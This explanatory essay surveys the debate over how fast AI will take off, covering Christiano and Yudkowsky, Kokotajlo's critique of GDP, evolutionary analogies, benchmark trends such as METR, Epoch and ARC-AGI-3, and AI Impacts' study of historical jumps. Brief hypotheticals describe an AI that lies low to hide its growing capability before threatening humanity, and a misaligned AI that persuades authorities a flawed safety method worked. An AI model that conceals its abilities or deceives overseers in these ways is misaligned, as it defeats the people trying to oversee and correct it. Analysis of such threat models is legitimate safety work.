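2. A slightly worse AGI would already transform the world, with economic growth and military power almost as great as the strongest AI would bring.
3. The strongest AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed.

The easier system is not always built first, since people sometimes skip the easy version. Christiano thought the profit motive would keep them from skipping it in this case. If a company could raise some sum to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, he argued, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AGI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the profits over those six months would be absurdly large. Military advantage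 works in the same way, since a rival that spent less, but earlier, could use its lead to seize the stronger project before it was ready.

For the claim that a slightly worse AGI would be nearly as useful, he relied on what developers aim for. One reader summarised the idea, and Christiano accepted the summary. Developers trade some qualities of an AI against others, such as generality against speed, in order to make it as useful as possible. The best combinations available to them improve gradually, so the best AI on the market does too. (This is also why Christiano thought the leap from chimpanzees to humans was a poor guide: evolution had not been trying to make chimpanzees useful.)

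Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed the post in a long written chat, where Christiano described his view more concretely. He said AI gets steadily more useful in each field until its output matches that of the people working there. How long takeoff lasts after that depends on how long AI takes to double its impact again, which he guessed would be roughly a year rather than weeks.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Suppose people produce 100 units of output a year, AI produces 1, and AI's contribution doubles every year while the human contribution stays constant. Total output barely grows at first, going from 101 to 102 in the first year and from 108 to 116 in the fourth. The takeoff is gradual, because output completes a four-year doubling near the end of the seventh year. By then AI produces slightly more than half of everything. If AI's contribution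 doubles every month instead, total output doubles within seven months and the takeoff is fast. The threshold in this example is about a tripling each year. If AI's contribution grows faster than that, output begins its first one-year doubling before it has finished a four-year one. Christiano's preferred figure of about a year for a doubling is fairly close to that threshold.

### A larger impact, sooner

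Christiano concluded that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. His comparison holds fixed the date when superintelligence arrives. If that date is 2040 on both views, then on his view the economy of 2037 is already growing faster than anyone alive has seen, while on the fast view 2037 is an ordinary year.

Yudkowsky called this framing "disingenuous". He said the date when superintelligence becomes reachable is itself in dispute and depends on how thinking ability improves with more resources. He thought slow-takeoff views usually put AI's large effects further in the future. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts rising a little before the fast curve peaks, climbs gradually, and peaks later. Someone who expects a sudden threshold might expect to cross it in 2030, with no four-year boom beforehand.

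Both statements can be true because one holds the arrival of superintelligence fixed and the other holds the present fixed. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", partly out of concern that confusion over the terms will have consequences outside the debate.

### What people would notice, and for how long

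Christiano thought a gradual takeoff would make it quite obvious that AI was going to transform the world, well before AI could cause a catastrophe. People would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond. But all of this would happen over only a few years, in a rapidly changing world, and he warned that people could easily "drop the ball" unless they prepared in advance.

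The halving curve gives a rough idea of how few years Christiano might have meant. If governments accept that something extraordinary is happening only when the four-year doubling is complete, they have two years before the one-year doubling begins. If they accept it when output is growing at 9% a year, about three times the normal rate, they have roughly nine.

Christiano did not rule out a fast takeoff. Alexander reported that he gave it a one-in-three chance, and in a later comment Christiano put it at about 30%, counting any one-year doubling without a four-year doubling before it. He put 10 to 20% on the stranger world that Yudkowsky had in mind. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely, even without a technical surprise, if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. Any argument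 from continuity has this gap because it assumes that people use each system as soon as it becomes useful.

### Yudkowsky's answer

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's description of the fast view before addressing the argument. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds, and never to reach 3,000%.

Yudkowsky was willing to grant that something slightly worse always comes first, but he thought this usually didn't matter, because an earlier system can share nearly all the technology of a later one and have almost none of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but in his judgment only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. He also asked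 where to find the cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky's examples show that the inference can fail but not how often, and he picked them because they were striking. AI Impacts had tried to count such cases systematically the year before. Christiano replied that jumps of this kind mostly happen where few people have been trying. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had made its leap because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers, and that even this leap amounted to only a few years of progress. By the time anyone could build AGI, he expected the industry to have invested trillions of dollars, leaving no neglected areas where an easy win could be found. He added that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if an industry that had spent only $100 billion on research in its whole history then spent $1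 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky didn't believe that investment would go to the right approach. He said that Christiano could be right only if the path to AGI held no secrets, meaning that nobody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anybody else had spent a hundred million on it. He thought the history of technology was full of counterexamples, such as the Wright Flyer, which was a small project compared with everything people were spending on transport. In his view, a trillion dollars might go into what looks like AI research while the system that mattered might be an odd prototype outside the main effort. This is probably the deepest disagreement between them, and it is at least as much about markets as about AI. One reader of the 2018 post suggested that the two sides differed less over months or years than over whether AGI would be preceded by a "proto-AGI"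 that was nearly as good in every strategically important way.

He also denied that a nearly-as-good AI would show up in the economic figures. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He said regulators also set the pace for houses and self-driving cars. Christiano answered by listing things that better technology could improve a great deal, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines, and said it was improbable that every government in the world would refuse to build them. That is a reasonable reply, but meeting the test would take much more than one willing country. A country with a tenth of world output would have to grow about elevenfold in four years to double the total by itself.

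An AI might also have reasons to keep its effects small. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to lie low for a year, during which its abilities grow smoothly but output grows more slowly than those abilities would suggest.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's assumption that everybody would be alarmed was also wishful. He pointed to Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet regulators moved slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories.

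Christiano's main complaint in return was that Yudkowsky claimed credit for past surprises without saying beforehand what would surprise him. He offered a forecast about Codex, OpenAI's newly released code-writing model. It would start by earning less than about $10 million a year, and its revenue would roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano then suggested betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like the beginning of what Christiano predicted. They didn't settle the terms, and Christiano noted that Yudkowsky could not win before the world ended.

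### Is output the right thing to watch?

Kokotajlo criticized the use of GDP to measure takeoff in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that people concerned about AI risk should care about the "point of no return", the time at which they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That could come years before economic growth accelerates.

His reasoning is simple. Some set of AI abilities will eventually make the economy grow faster, after a delay. Some set of abilities, perhaps a different one, will bring about the point of no return, after a delay of its own. Unless the abilities arrive together and the delays are similar, the two events may fall years apart. He gave several reasons why the economic one might come second:

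- Speeding up the whole economy means automating a great many jobs, which requires AI that costs less than people. A political faction could take its advice from a single AI that costs a million dollars a day.
- New products need factories and chip plants, which take years to build. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- A misaligned AI doesn't have to defeat anyone if it can persuade the authorities that a defective safety method worked, especially if plenty of respected people already believe so.
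- Superpowers in a cold war might keep their best AI for themselves, so that little of it ever reaches the market.

Kokotajlo thought the point of no return might also come as output began to accelerate, or years later, and he thought this uncertainty supported his view that output is a poor proxy.

Kokotajlo also argued from history that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Christiano had once compared AI to a faster industrial revolution, and on that comparison the AI counterpart of colonial conquest might be over before the counterpart of economic acceleration had begun. A commenter disputed the dates, arguing that growth was already very fast in 1700 by the standards of the time. World population had grown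 by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.18% a year over the next two centuries, and Britain's growth had risen further, from 0.14% to 0.39%. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

His two invented scenarios make a stronger case against Christiano's test than the historical examples do, because they challenge it directly. In one, companies invent robots and self-driving cars years before they can deploy them widely. Everybody is alarmed about AI, small failures provide lessons, and many different AI systems compete, but an AGI passes the point of no return before the new products reach the market. Economic growth then jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. Christiano's test counts this as a fast takeoff, even though people had most of the advantages he associated with a slow one.

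In the other scenario, a government requisitions its country's main computing centres and trains a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI outmanoeuvres its opponents, and the point of no return passes quickly. But the AGI is too expensive to transform the economy, and various restrictions hold it back. Output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which makes this takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

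Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions people hope it will bring: small failures that teach lessons, variety among AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, progress spread across many projects, and a world that has already become strange. He conceded that nobody could resolve a bet on this definition. Christiano's test is far easier to check, but it may give a result of "slow" after the important decisions have already been made.

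### AI progress since 2018

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Researchers have since built some candidates for that axis. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's newest flagship a score of 167.

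Epoch found one change of pace, in April 2024, after which the best score rose around 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. At that rate, the score should have risen about 16 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra, and it rose 17.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

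The doubling time of these horizons depends on the period measured. In METR's January table it is about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. A correction METR described in March 2026 then lowered recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon that requires success 80% of the time.

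At one doubling every 89 days, two years bring about eight doublings, which would take nearly four and a half years at the 196-day pace. A forecaster who extended the long-run trend from the start of 2024 would have been badly wrong two years later, but the error would have built up over a series of releases. AI Impacts would call this an acceleration, not a discontinuity, because no single system was far above the one before it.

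On measured abilities, the record since 2018 looks more like Christiano's picture than like a long plateau followed by a leap. He predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on, and METR's measurements, which rely heavily on software tasks, have shown something close to that. The record is weaker evidence about what happens next. The AI in Astral Codex Ten's other example has an IQ that triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, yet both years look the same on a logarithmic graph. Yudkowsky also said that his view permits years of useful AI before the threshold, so a smooth index up to 2026 is only slight evidence against it.

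### World growth in 2026

Christiano's economic test has hardly begun. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). At 3.1% a year, the world economy would take nearly 23 years to double.

AI contributes to these figures mostly through spending. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* reports that the IMF credits investment in AI infrastructure with offsetting much of the damage from a war in the Middle East and high oil prices, and that its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called that investment a key factor in keeping growth near 3%. Building data centres and chips adds to output whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful. Christiano expected investment to rise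 rapidly, largely in the hope of future profits, so the boom fits his account. But he meant something larger by things getting crazy, with Google alone investing hundreds of billions of dollars in automating AI research and the industry eventually investing trillions.

Growth of 3% is so far very weak evidence against Christiano's view. In the example with 100 units of human output, AI added only 1% to the total in the first year, even though its contribution was doubling annually. Yudkowsky also predicted ordinary growth at this stage, because he expected growth to stay ordinary until the end. The two forecasts can be told apart only when AI makes up a sizeable share of output, or if an AI does something drastic before then.

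Timing is a more serious problem for Christiano. If the IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2029. One later commenter argued on similar grounds that people who think takeoff has already begun, or that AGI is only a few years away, are describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff, even if benchmark progress looks smooth. Anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030 has to expect either that this extraordinary growth will start within about fifteen months or that the test will fail.

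## Reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI

Christiano's case for gradual takeoff depends on an AI nearly as good as AGI being nearly as useful. Anyone who thinks this pattern usually holds for technology but expects it to fail for AGI has to explain what makes AGI different. In a February 2018 review, AI Impacts collected eleven such explanations, including recursive self-improvement, which was central to the 2008 debate. It started from the premise that large jumps are rare in technology generally, asked whether each explanation made AGI an exception, and in most cases stated what would change its mind. It found none of them convincing but called the question open.

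The explanations also differ on whether the last systems before a jump would show a milder form of the danger to come or give no useful warning.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument from human evolution runs roughly like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are three or four times larger but otherwise much alike.
2. Humans build nuclear plants and fly to the Moon, and chimpanzees do nothing comparable.
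3. A modest change to an ape's brain therefore produced an enormous gain in ability.
4. A modest change to a fairly weak AI might do the same.

In his 2021 chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than a tenth of its effect on the world. He argued that no other primate can drive a car even at ten times the human accident rate. He also pointed out that nobody's ancestors evolved to do metallurgy or nuclear physics, so a fairly small number of genes must have made all these fields possible together.

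Christiano replied that chimpanzees are nearly useless because natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, not useful ones. An ape that is slightly better at passing on what it knows gains little from this itself, and the benefit to its group may take generations to appear. AI developers will favour useful systems at every stage, so Christiano expected an AI at the chimpanzee stage to be quite useful already. AI Impacts made the same objection. It thought that selecting directly for human-like success would probably produce agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat worse. It also suspected that humans owe more of their success to language and group intelligence than to individual brainpower.

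Hanson developed that last idea in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He deferred to research on human uniqueness, which in his reading traces the difference to culture, the ability to accumulate discoveries across generations. Culture needed only modest improvements in watching others, copying them, controlling the hands and making distinct sounds. Since the two brains look much the same in fine detail, Hanson concluded that there was probably no fundamental design change to find. But on his account, modest improvements carried humans past a threshold and then they took off, which is close to what people who expect a jump worry about.

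Such a threshold could arise because small gains in copying accuracy let a skill survive much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes down a chain about 1 / (1 − *p*) learners long. That is ten learners at 90%, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. Ngo used the step from 90% to 95% to suggest that culture becomes useful abruptly. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still rise smoothly.

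Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave a different explanation for the human takeoff in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He guessed that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. Before culture, all of that learning died with the animal. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. Pope argued that AI developers don't have waste on this scale to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run. He still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. He expected it to be less abrupt than the human one, and thought researchers could study both processes in existing systems.

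Pope's numbers show that culture could have caused the human jump, but not that it did. A reply, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, warns against inferring causes from the traits of modern humans. By analogy, chihuahuas are now very different from wolves, but nobody would attribute the difference to a hidden surplus of loyalty in their ancestors.

In 2020 Ngo split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first was that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second was that AI researchers will keep finding the simple changes that make their systems more useful. He gave the first a probability of about 50% and the second 30%. The field of AI had dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*, and Ngo doubted that anyone who had only seen chimpanzees would have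 predicted what culture could do. An overlooked idea may also be more powerful if it is found later, because researchers can then run it on far more computing power.

A commenter multiplied Ngo's figures and found that Christiano's reply had only a 15% chance of being right, if it needed both claims and the two were independent. Yet Ngo had said he moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. Ngo answered that the discussion was by then several steps from the original question, and that each step made it less certain they were arguing about the right thing.

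Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo was wrong to compare how clever evolution and researchers are. He thought the difference lay in what each selects for. He imagined studying physics for years and then learning abstract algebra very quickly, so that his skill at algebra would jump suddenly but his skill at physics would not. In the same way, he argued, if developers aim at usefulness, usefulness should rise fairly smoothly even if they are clumsy.

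Shah's example is less reassuring about danger because the skill that jumps is one he wasn't aiming for. Customers pay for useful work, not for an AI's ability to deceive its makers, so Christiano's reply gives no assurance that this ability will rise smoothly. It might anyway, since an AI needs to understand people both to help them and to fool them.

If human evolution is a good guide to AI, people will learn almost nothing about what follows the jump by studying the system just before it, just as nobody could have predicted cities from watching chimpanzees. If Christiano is right, the AI system comparable to a chimpanzee will already be doing useful work, and people will at least see how it fails.

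### One algorithm or many small tools

Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple method. People discover simple technologies in a few steps, so if the technology is valuable, each step is worth a great deal. Whoever finds the method, or the last missing piece of it, would then leap ahead. AI Impacts listed some reasons to think intelligence is simple. Evolution produced it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go might be nearly all that anyone needs for a large class of intellectual work. Deep learning might even be the method already, needing only more hardware and adjustment.

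The case for a jump is weaker if human-level AI comes from deep learning, because companies can add computing power gradually. AI Impacts thought that if extra hardware brought disproportionately large gains, developers would have bought it long before their systems reached human level. It also objected to the argument that finding a missing piece could cause a jump, because society has invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. It said it would find this argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

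Hanson put the same dispute in terms of lumpiness, meaning how much of a field's progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. He told AI Impacts that people who believe in a simple essence of intelligence tend to picture John von Neumann, and to assume that he must have been better than other people at about five things and could not have been better at 100,000. Hanson thought that most of the value in any toolkit, whether a worker's, a company's or a nation's, lies in its many specific tools, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be an exception.

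Hanson's evidence came mostly from outside AI. The best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He also used citation counts. Most papers receive few citations, and the most-cited papers collect a relatively small share of the total. He said the distribution looks the same in every field, including mathematics, which people tend to imagine as a handful of powerful results. The year before, he had challenged those who thought machine learning was exceptional to look for unusually lumpy citations there, and he expected them to find none.

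Citations may be a poor measure of lumpiness. If researchers in every field give the most citations to the best paper of the year, the second most to the next best, and so on, the distribution will have the same shape whether the best paper is a breakthrough or a small improvement. Hanson had noticed this possibility and thought it unlikely, but a measure that gives the same result for every field can't do much to show which fields are lumpy.

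Lumpiness matters for warning because it determines how much anyone can know about when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI is 200 years away on average, roughly the distance Hanson had in mind. If it needs one discovery that could come at any moment, the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year. Hanson agreed that this was high enough to justify doing something. If AGI instead needs a hundred discoveries, arriving one after another at random intervals that average two years, the expected total is still 200 years. But the typical error falls from 200 years to about 20, and the chance of finishing within the next five years is practically zero. People can also track progress by counting the discoveries made so far, which they can't do when only one is needed.

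Hanson distinguished this from a second kind of lumpiness in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to Drexler's forecast of many specialised AI services. Even if advances are small, tasks might be lumpy, with one system doing a wide range of jobs much more efficiently than many systems doing one each. Both Drexler and Hanson doubted this, and Hanson compared the idea to the old, mistaken prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms. Shah, however, expected a single general AI to outperform a collection of services at most tasks, because systems trained as a whole had already overtaken ones assembled from parts in vision and language.

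Shah has so far been closer to the truth about tasks, since the leading laboratories now sell general models that write code, do mathematics and answer medical questions. Hanson has been closer on advances, since the measurements described in the previous section show models improving over a series of releases. A single AI can therefore do many different tasks even if its abilities developed gradually.

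A general system that improves release by release gives fairly good warning, because people see weaker versions of most of what it will later do, unless the ability that matters is the one still missing. If a system still fails at long plans, for instance, people might learn nothing about what it would plan.

### AlphaGo Zero

Early versions of AlphaGo learned partly from the games of human experts. In October 2017 DeepMind reported AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. It became superhuman after three days and was the strongest version yet, though it needed only four of Google's specialised AI chips to play. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in *A big step for AI*, a commentary on the result, that it "massively outperforms" an AlphaGo that was already superhuman.

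In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of his 2008 argument with Hanson. He recalled Hanson arguing that accumulated human knowledge and a market of specialised components would prevent any one AI project from gaining ability very quickly. But AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, replaced two neural networks with one, and came from a single laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than any human, and no program had needed to improve itself. Yudkowsky added that he would have lost money betting against that speed.

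He knew that Go was a special case, a closed game in which a program can generate all its own practice. He wrote that someone could still defend Hanson by claiming that even a very fast mind would be slow to learn some vital facts about the real world. He wanted people to write that assumption down so they could watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He had never claimed to know all such tools, only that simple tools would not be enough for work as broad as the world economy. He added that a single lump of progress is weak evidence about lumps in general, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change anybody's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

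AI Impacts considered AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several games, and asked whether anyone had previously been trying to build a single program that played many games well. If few people had, a large gain might only show that the problem had been neglected. The same question applies to any apparent leap. AI Impacts hadn't investigated, but said it would think jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working on. Go might qualify, since programmers had worked on it for decades, though Christiano thought they had been too few and too poorly funded.

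OpenAI's language models may have been a second lump. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay some years later, Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which combined a simple, standard design with enormous computing power and beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky on simplicity but is weaker evidence of suddenness, because OpenAI got from one model to the next largely by making it bigger, a step that anyone with a budget could foresee.

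Outsiders had some notice of AlphaGo's strength before it played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky later remembered forecasters giving it a 20% chance, but a reader who checked found about 65% on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open the day before the match. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, trained in three days, and its weaker versions existed only inside DeepMind, for a few hours each. Those versions could not have shown a milder form of any danger, because a Go program is harmless whether it plays badly or well. If a laboratory trained a general AI in the same way, only people who stopped to test it during training could see its weaker stages.

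### Uneven skills

To replace a person in a job, a machine has to be good enough at every part of it. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far better than the person's. AI Impacts gave the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to be allowed on the road. Bicycle safety would improve abruptly when the cars became common. Likewise, the first AI to match people at everything would be far better than them at many things.

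Suppose a job needs five skills, and a person scores 100 at each. An AI scores 300, 250, 200, 150 and 60, and its lowest score rises by ten points a year. Working alone, the AI can't do the job for four years, then suddenly replaces the person and does much better on four of the five skills. AI Impacts replied that a person can supply the fifth skill now and let the AI do the rest, as drivers already use computers to navigate. It also noted that one kind of system often replaces another, so if uneven abilities caused large jumps, such jumps should be more common.

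AI Impacts acknowledged that people can't gain all of a machine's abilities by working with it. They can't work at a computer's speed, for example, while they are still directing it. The work speeds up suddenly once no person is needed, just as a laboratory's research speeds up most when its last human steps are automated. This exception matters for AGI because speed is one of the things people fear about it.

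A closely related argument is that a smooth improvement can cross a threshold in value, as when a slightly better boat is the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts responded with a hypothetical in which guns become a hundred times more useful if their bullets fly at just over 500 metres a second. Makers who could manage only 100 metres a second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would not. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since their explosive power per kilogram jumped while their cost-effectiveness did not clearly do so. AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument. Even if it is right, a jump in a weapon's power still matters to the people it is used against, whatever its value for money.

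AI Impacts found it hard to imagine AGI starting out high on an entirely new and important measure, because a broader, older measure would nearly always jump too. For example, an ability that revolutionised the economy should suddenly change how well people can turn resources into profit. AI Impacts would take the idea more seriously if someone found a counterexample.

Uneven systems give more warning than the other arguments imply. People can see their strong skills for years, and will probably also see some of the harm those skills can do. But people may judge the whole system by its weakest skill. Someone who watched the AI in the example fail every year at its fifth skill might conclude that it was far from replacing anyone.

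### ARC-AGI-3

In early 2026, ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, looked like a measure of just such a weak skill. It consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, similar to small video games, whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives the best AI score at the test's release as 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra two scores from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information to the model, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's moves.

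A model's score can rise much faster than its underlying ability. Suppose, for illustration, that solving an environment takes twenty correct moves in a row and that a model has the same chance of getting each move right. The last column shows the chance per move that would produce each score.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Chance of each move being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 76.7% |
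| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 94.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | 97.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | 99.995% |

On these assumptions, a model that already made the right move three times in four scored almost zero. To reach 62.7%, it had to cut its mistakes by about 90% over six months, which is fast, but the model already had some skill at the start. The real test is more complicated, and the column only illustrates how a demanding test can exaggerate a change.

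AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, but this test was new, so the only trend available is a crude one of around seven points a month, based on the two early scores. Extending it to 3 September predicts about 40%, which puts Astra's 62.7% about three months ahead. The large jumps that AI Impacts considered rare are worth more than ten years. If AI ability in general had leapt, a broader measure should have jumped too, but the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about as much as its trend predicted between GPT-5 and Astra. Most likely, models really did improve fairly fast at this kind of problem, and the test made the improvement look like a sudden jump.

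The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% has a different cause, since the model didn't change. The Next Web, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (September 2026), stressed that the scores don't show a gain over time. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it works. Many failures on the Standard harness may therefore have come from lost information rather than poor reasoning. Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the 33 that separated Astra from the best model of July.

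This is probably the most uncomfortable part of the result for anyone hoping for a warning. Ngo worried that researchers would overlook simple changes until those changes had become very powerful. Better software around an existing model is the sort he meant, although OpenAI had plainly not overlooked it here. Someone who tested Astra only on the Standard harness would have judged it well short of human performance. The next gain required no new training run, so people watching for the release of a stronger model would have missed it.

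## AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in past technology

In February 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump near human-level AI and weighed them against an "extremely low base rate" of jumps in technology generally. That base rate came from an unfinished collection of historical cases. AI Impacts had verified around five advances each worth more than about ten years of earlier progress, and it knew of several other likely ones. It published the full results only in April 2020, two years after both that review and Christiano's case for gradual takeoff, and by then jumps looked more common.

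### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump from the last known record in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the record had been rising by two units a year, a new invention that reaches 800 has made a gain that would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Since five years have passed, the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

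Subtracting the elapsed time keeps overdue progress from counting as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once, it scores zero.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of at least ten years and labelled those of a hundred years or more "large". A researcher then called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out. Columbus's second voyage in 1493 counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but it isn't among the robust cases, presumably because there was hardly any earlier trend.

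Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years, and that nuclear weapons then arrived in 1945 at around 4,500. To express this in years, someone has to decide how explosives would otherwise have gone on improving:

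- **Exponential trend.** Effectiveness had doubled twice in a thousand years, or once every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes 11.1 more doublings, which is about 5,600 years.
- **Linear trend.** Effectiveness had risen by 1.5 in a thousand years, or 0.0015 a year. A rise of 4,498 at that rate takes about 3 million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses an exponential trend and gives about 7,000 years. The difference from 5,600 could come from rounding. With 1.8 in place of 2 for the best earlier explosive, and 1,100 years in place of 1,000, the same calculation gives about 6,700. For a linear trend, AI Impacts claims only "over three thousand years", which is consistent with three million.

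The choice of trend matters little for nuclear weapons, which were thousands of years ahead under every version, but it matters a lot for smaller jumps. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa 2020) uses the example of suspension bridges. The longest grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken about 130 years at that pace. But if the trend between the same two figures is exponential, the bridge was only about 55 years ahead and no longer counts as a large jump.

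AI Impacts assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. The researchers kept the old trend after one surprising record, but generally accepted that a faster trend had begun after two in a row.

### How the count grew

AI Impacts began the project in 2015 by asking for examples. It offered bounties of $50 to $500 for good ones, as Discover magazine reported. It also asked on Facebook and Quora and searched Google for abrupt-looking graphs. It collected around ninety suggestions but did not finish investigating about fifty of them, often because it lacked data. It skipped measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

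For several years the search found few large jumps. In June 2017, Grace said that nuclear weapons were the only case her group had found that was substantially more than a century ahead of its trend (Davey 2017, *Using History to Chart the Future of AI*). High-temperature superconductors were close to a century ahead, and most other technologies showed either no jump or one of ten to thirty years. She concluded that "big jumps are fairly rare, so that should not be the default expectation."

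In April 2020 Grace reported ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of progress, and five more worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events exceeded the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the result to be remarkable. She wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)".

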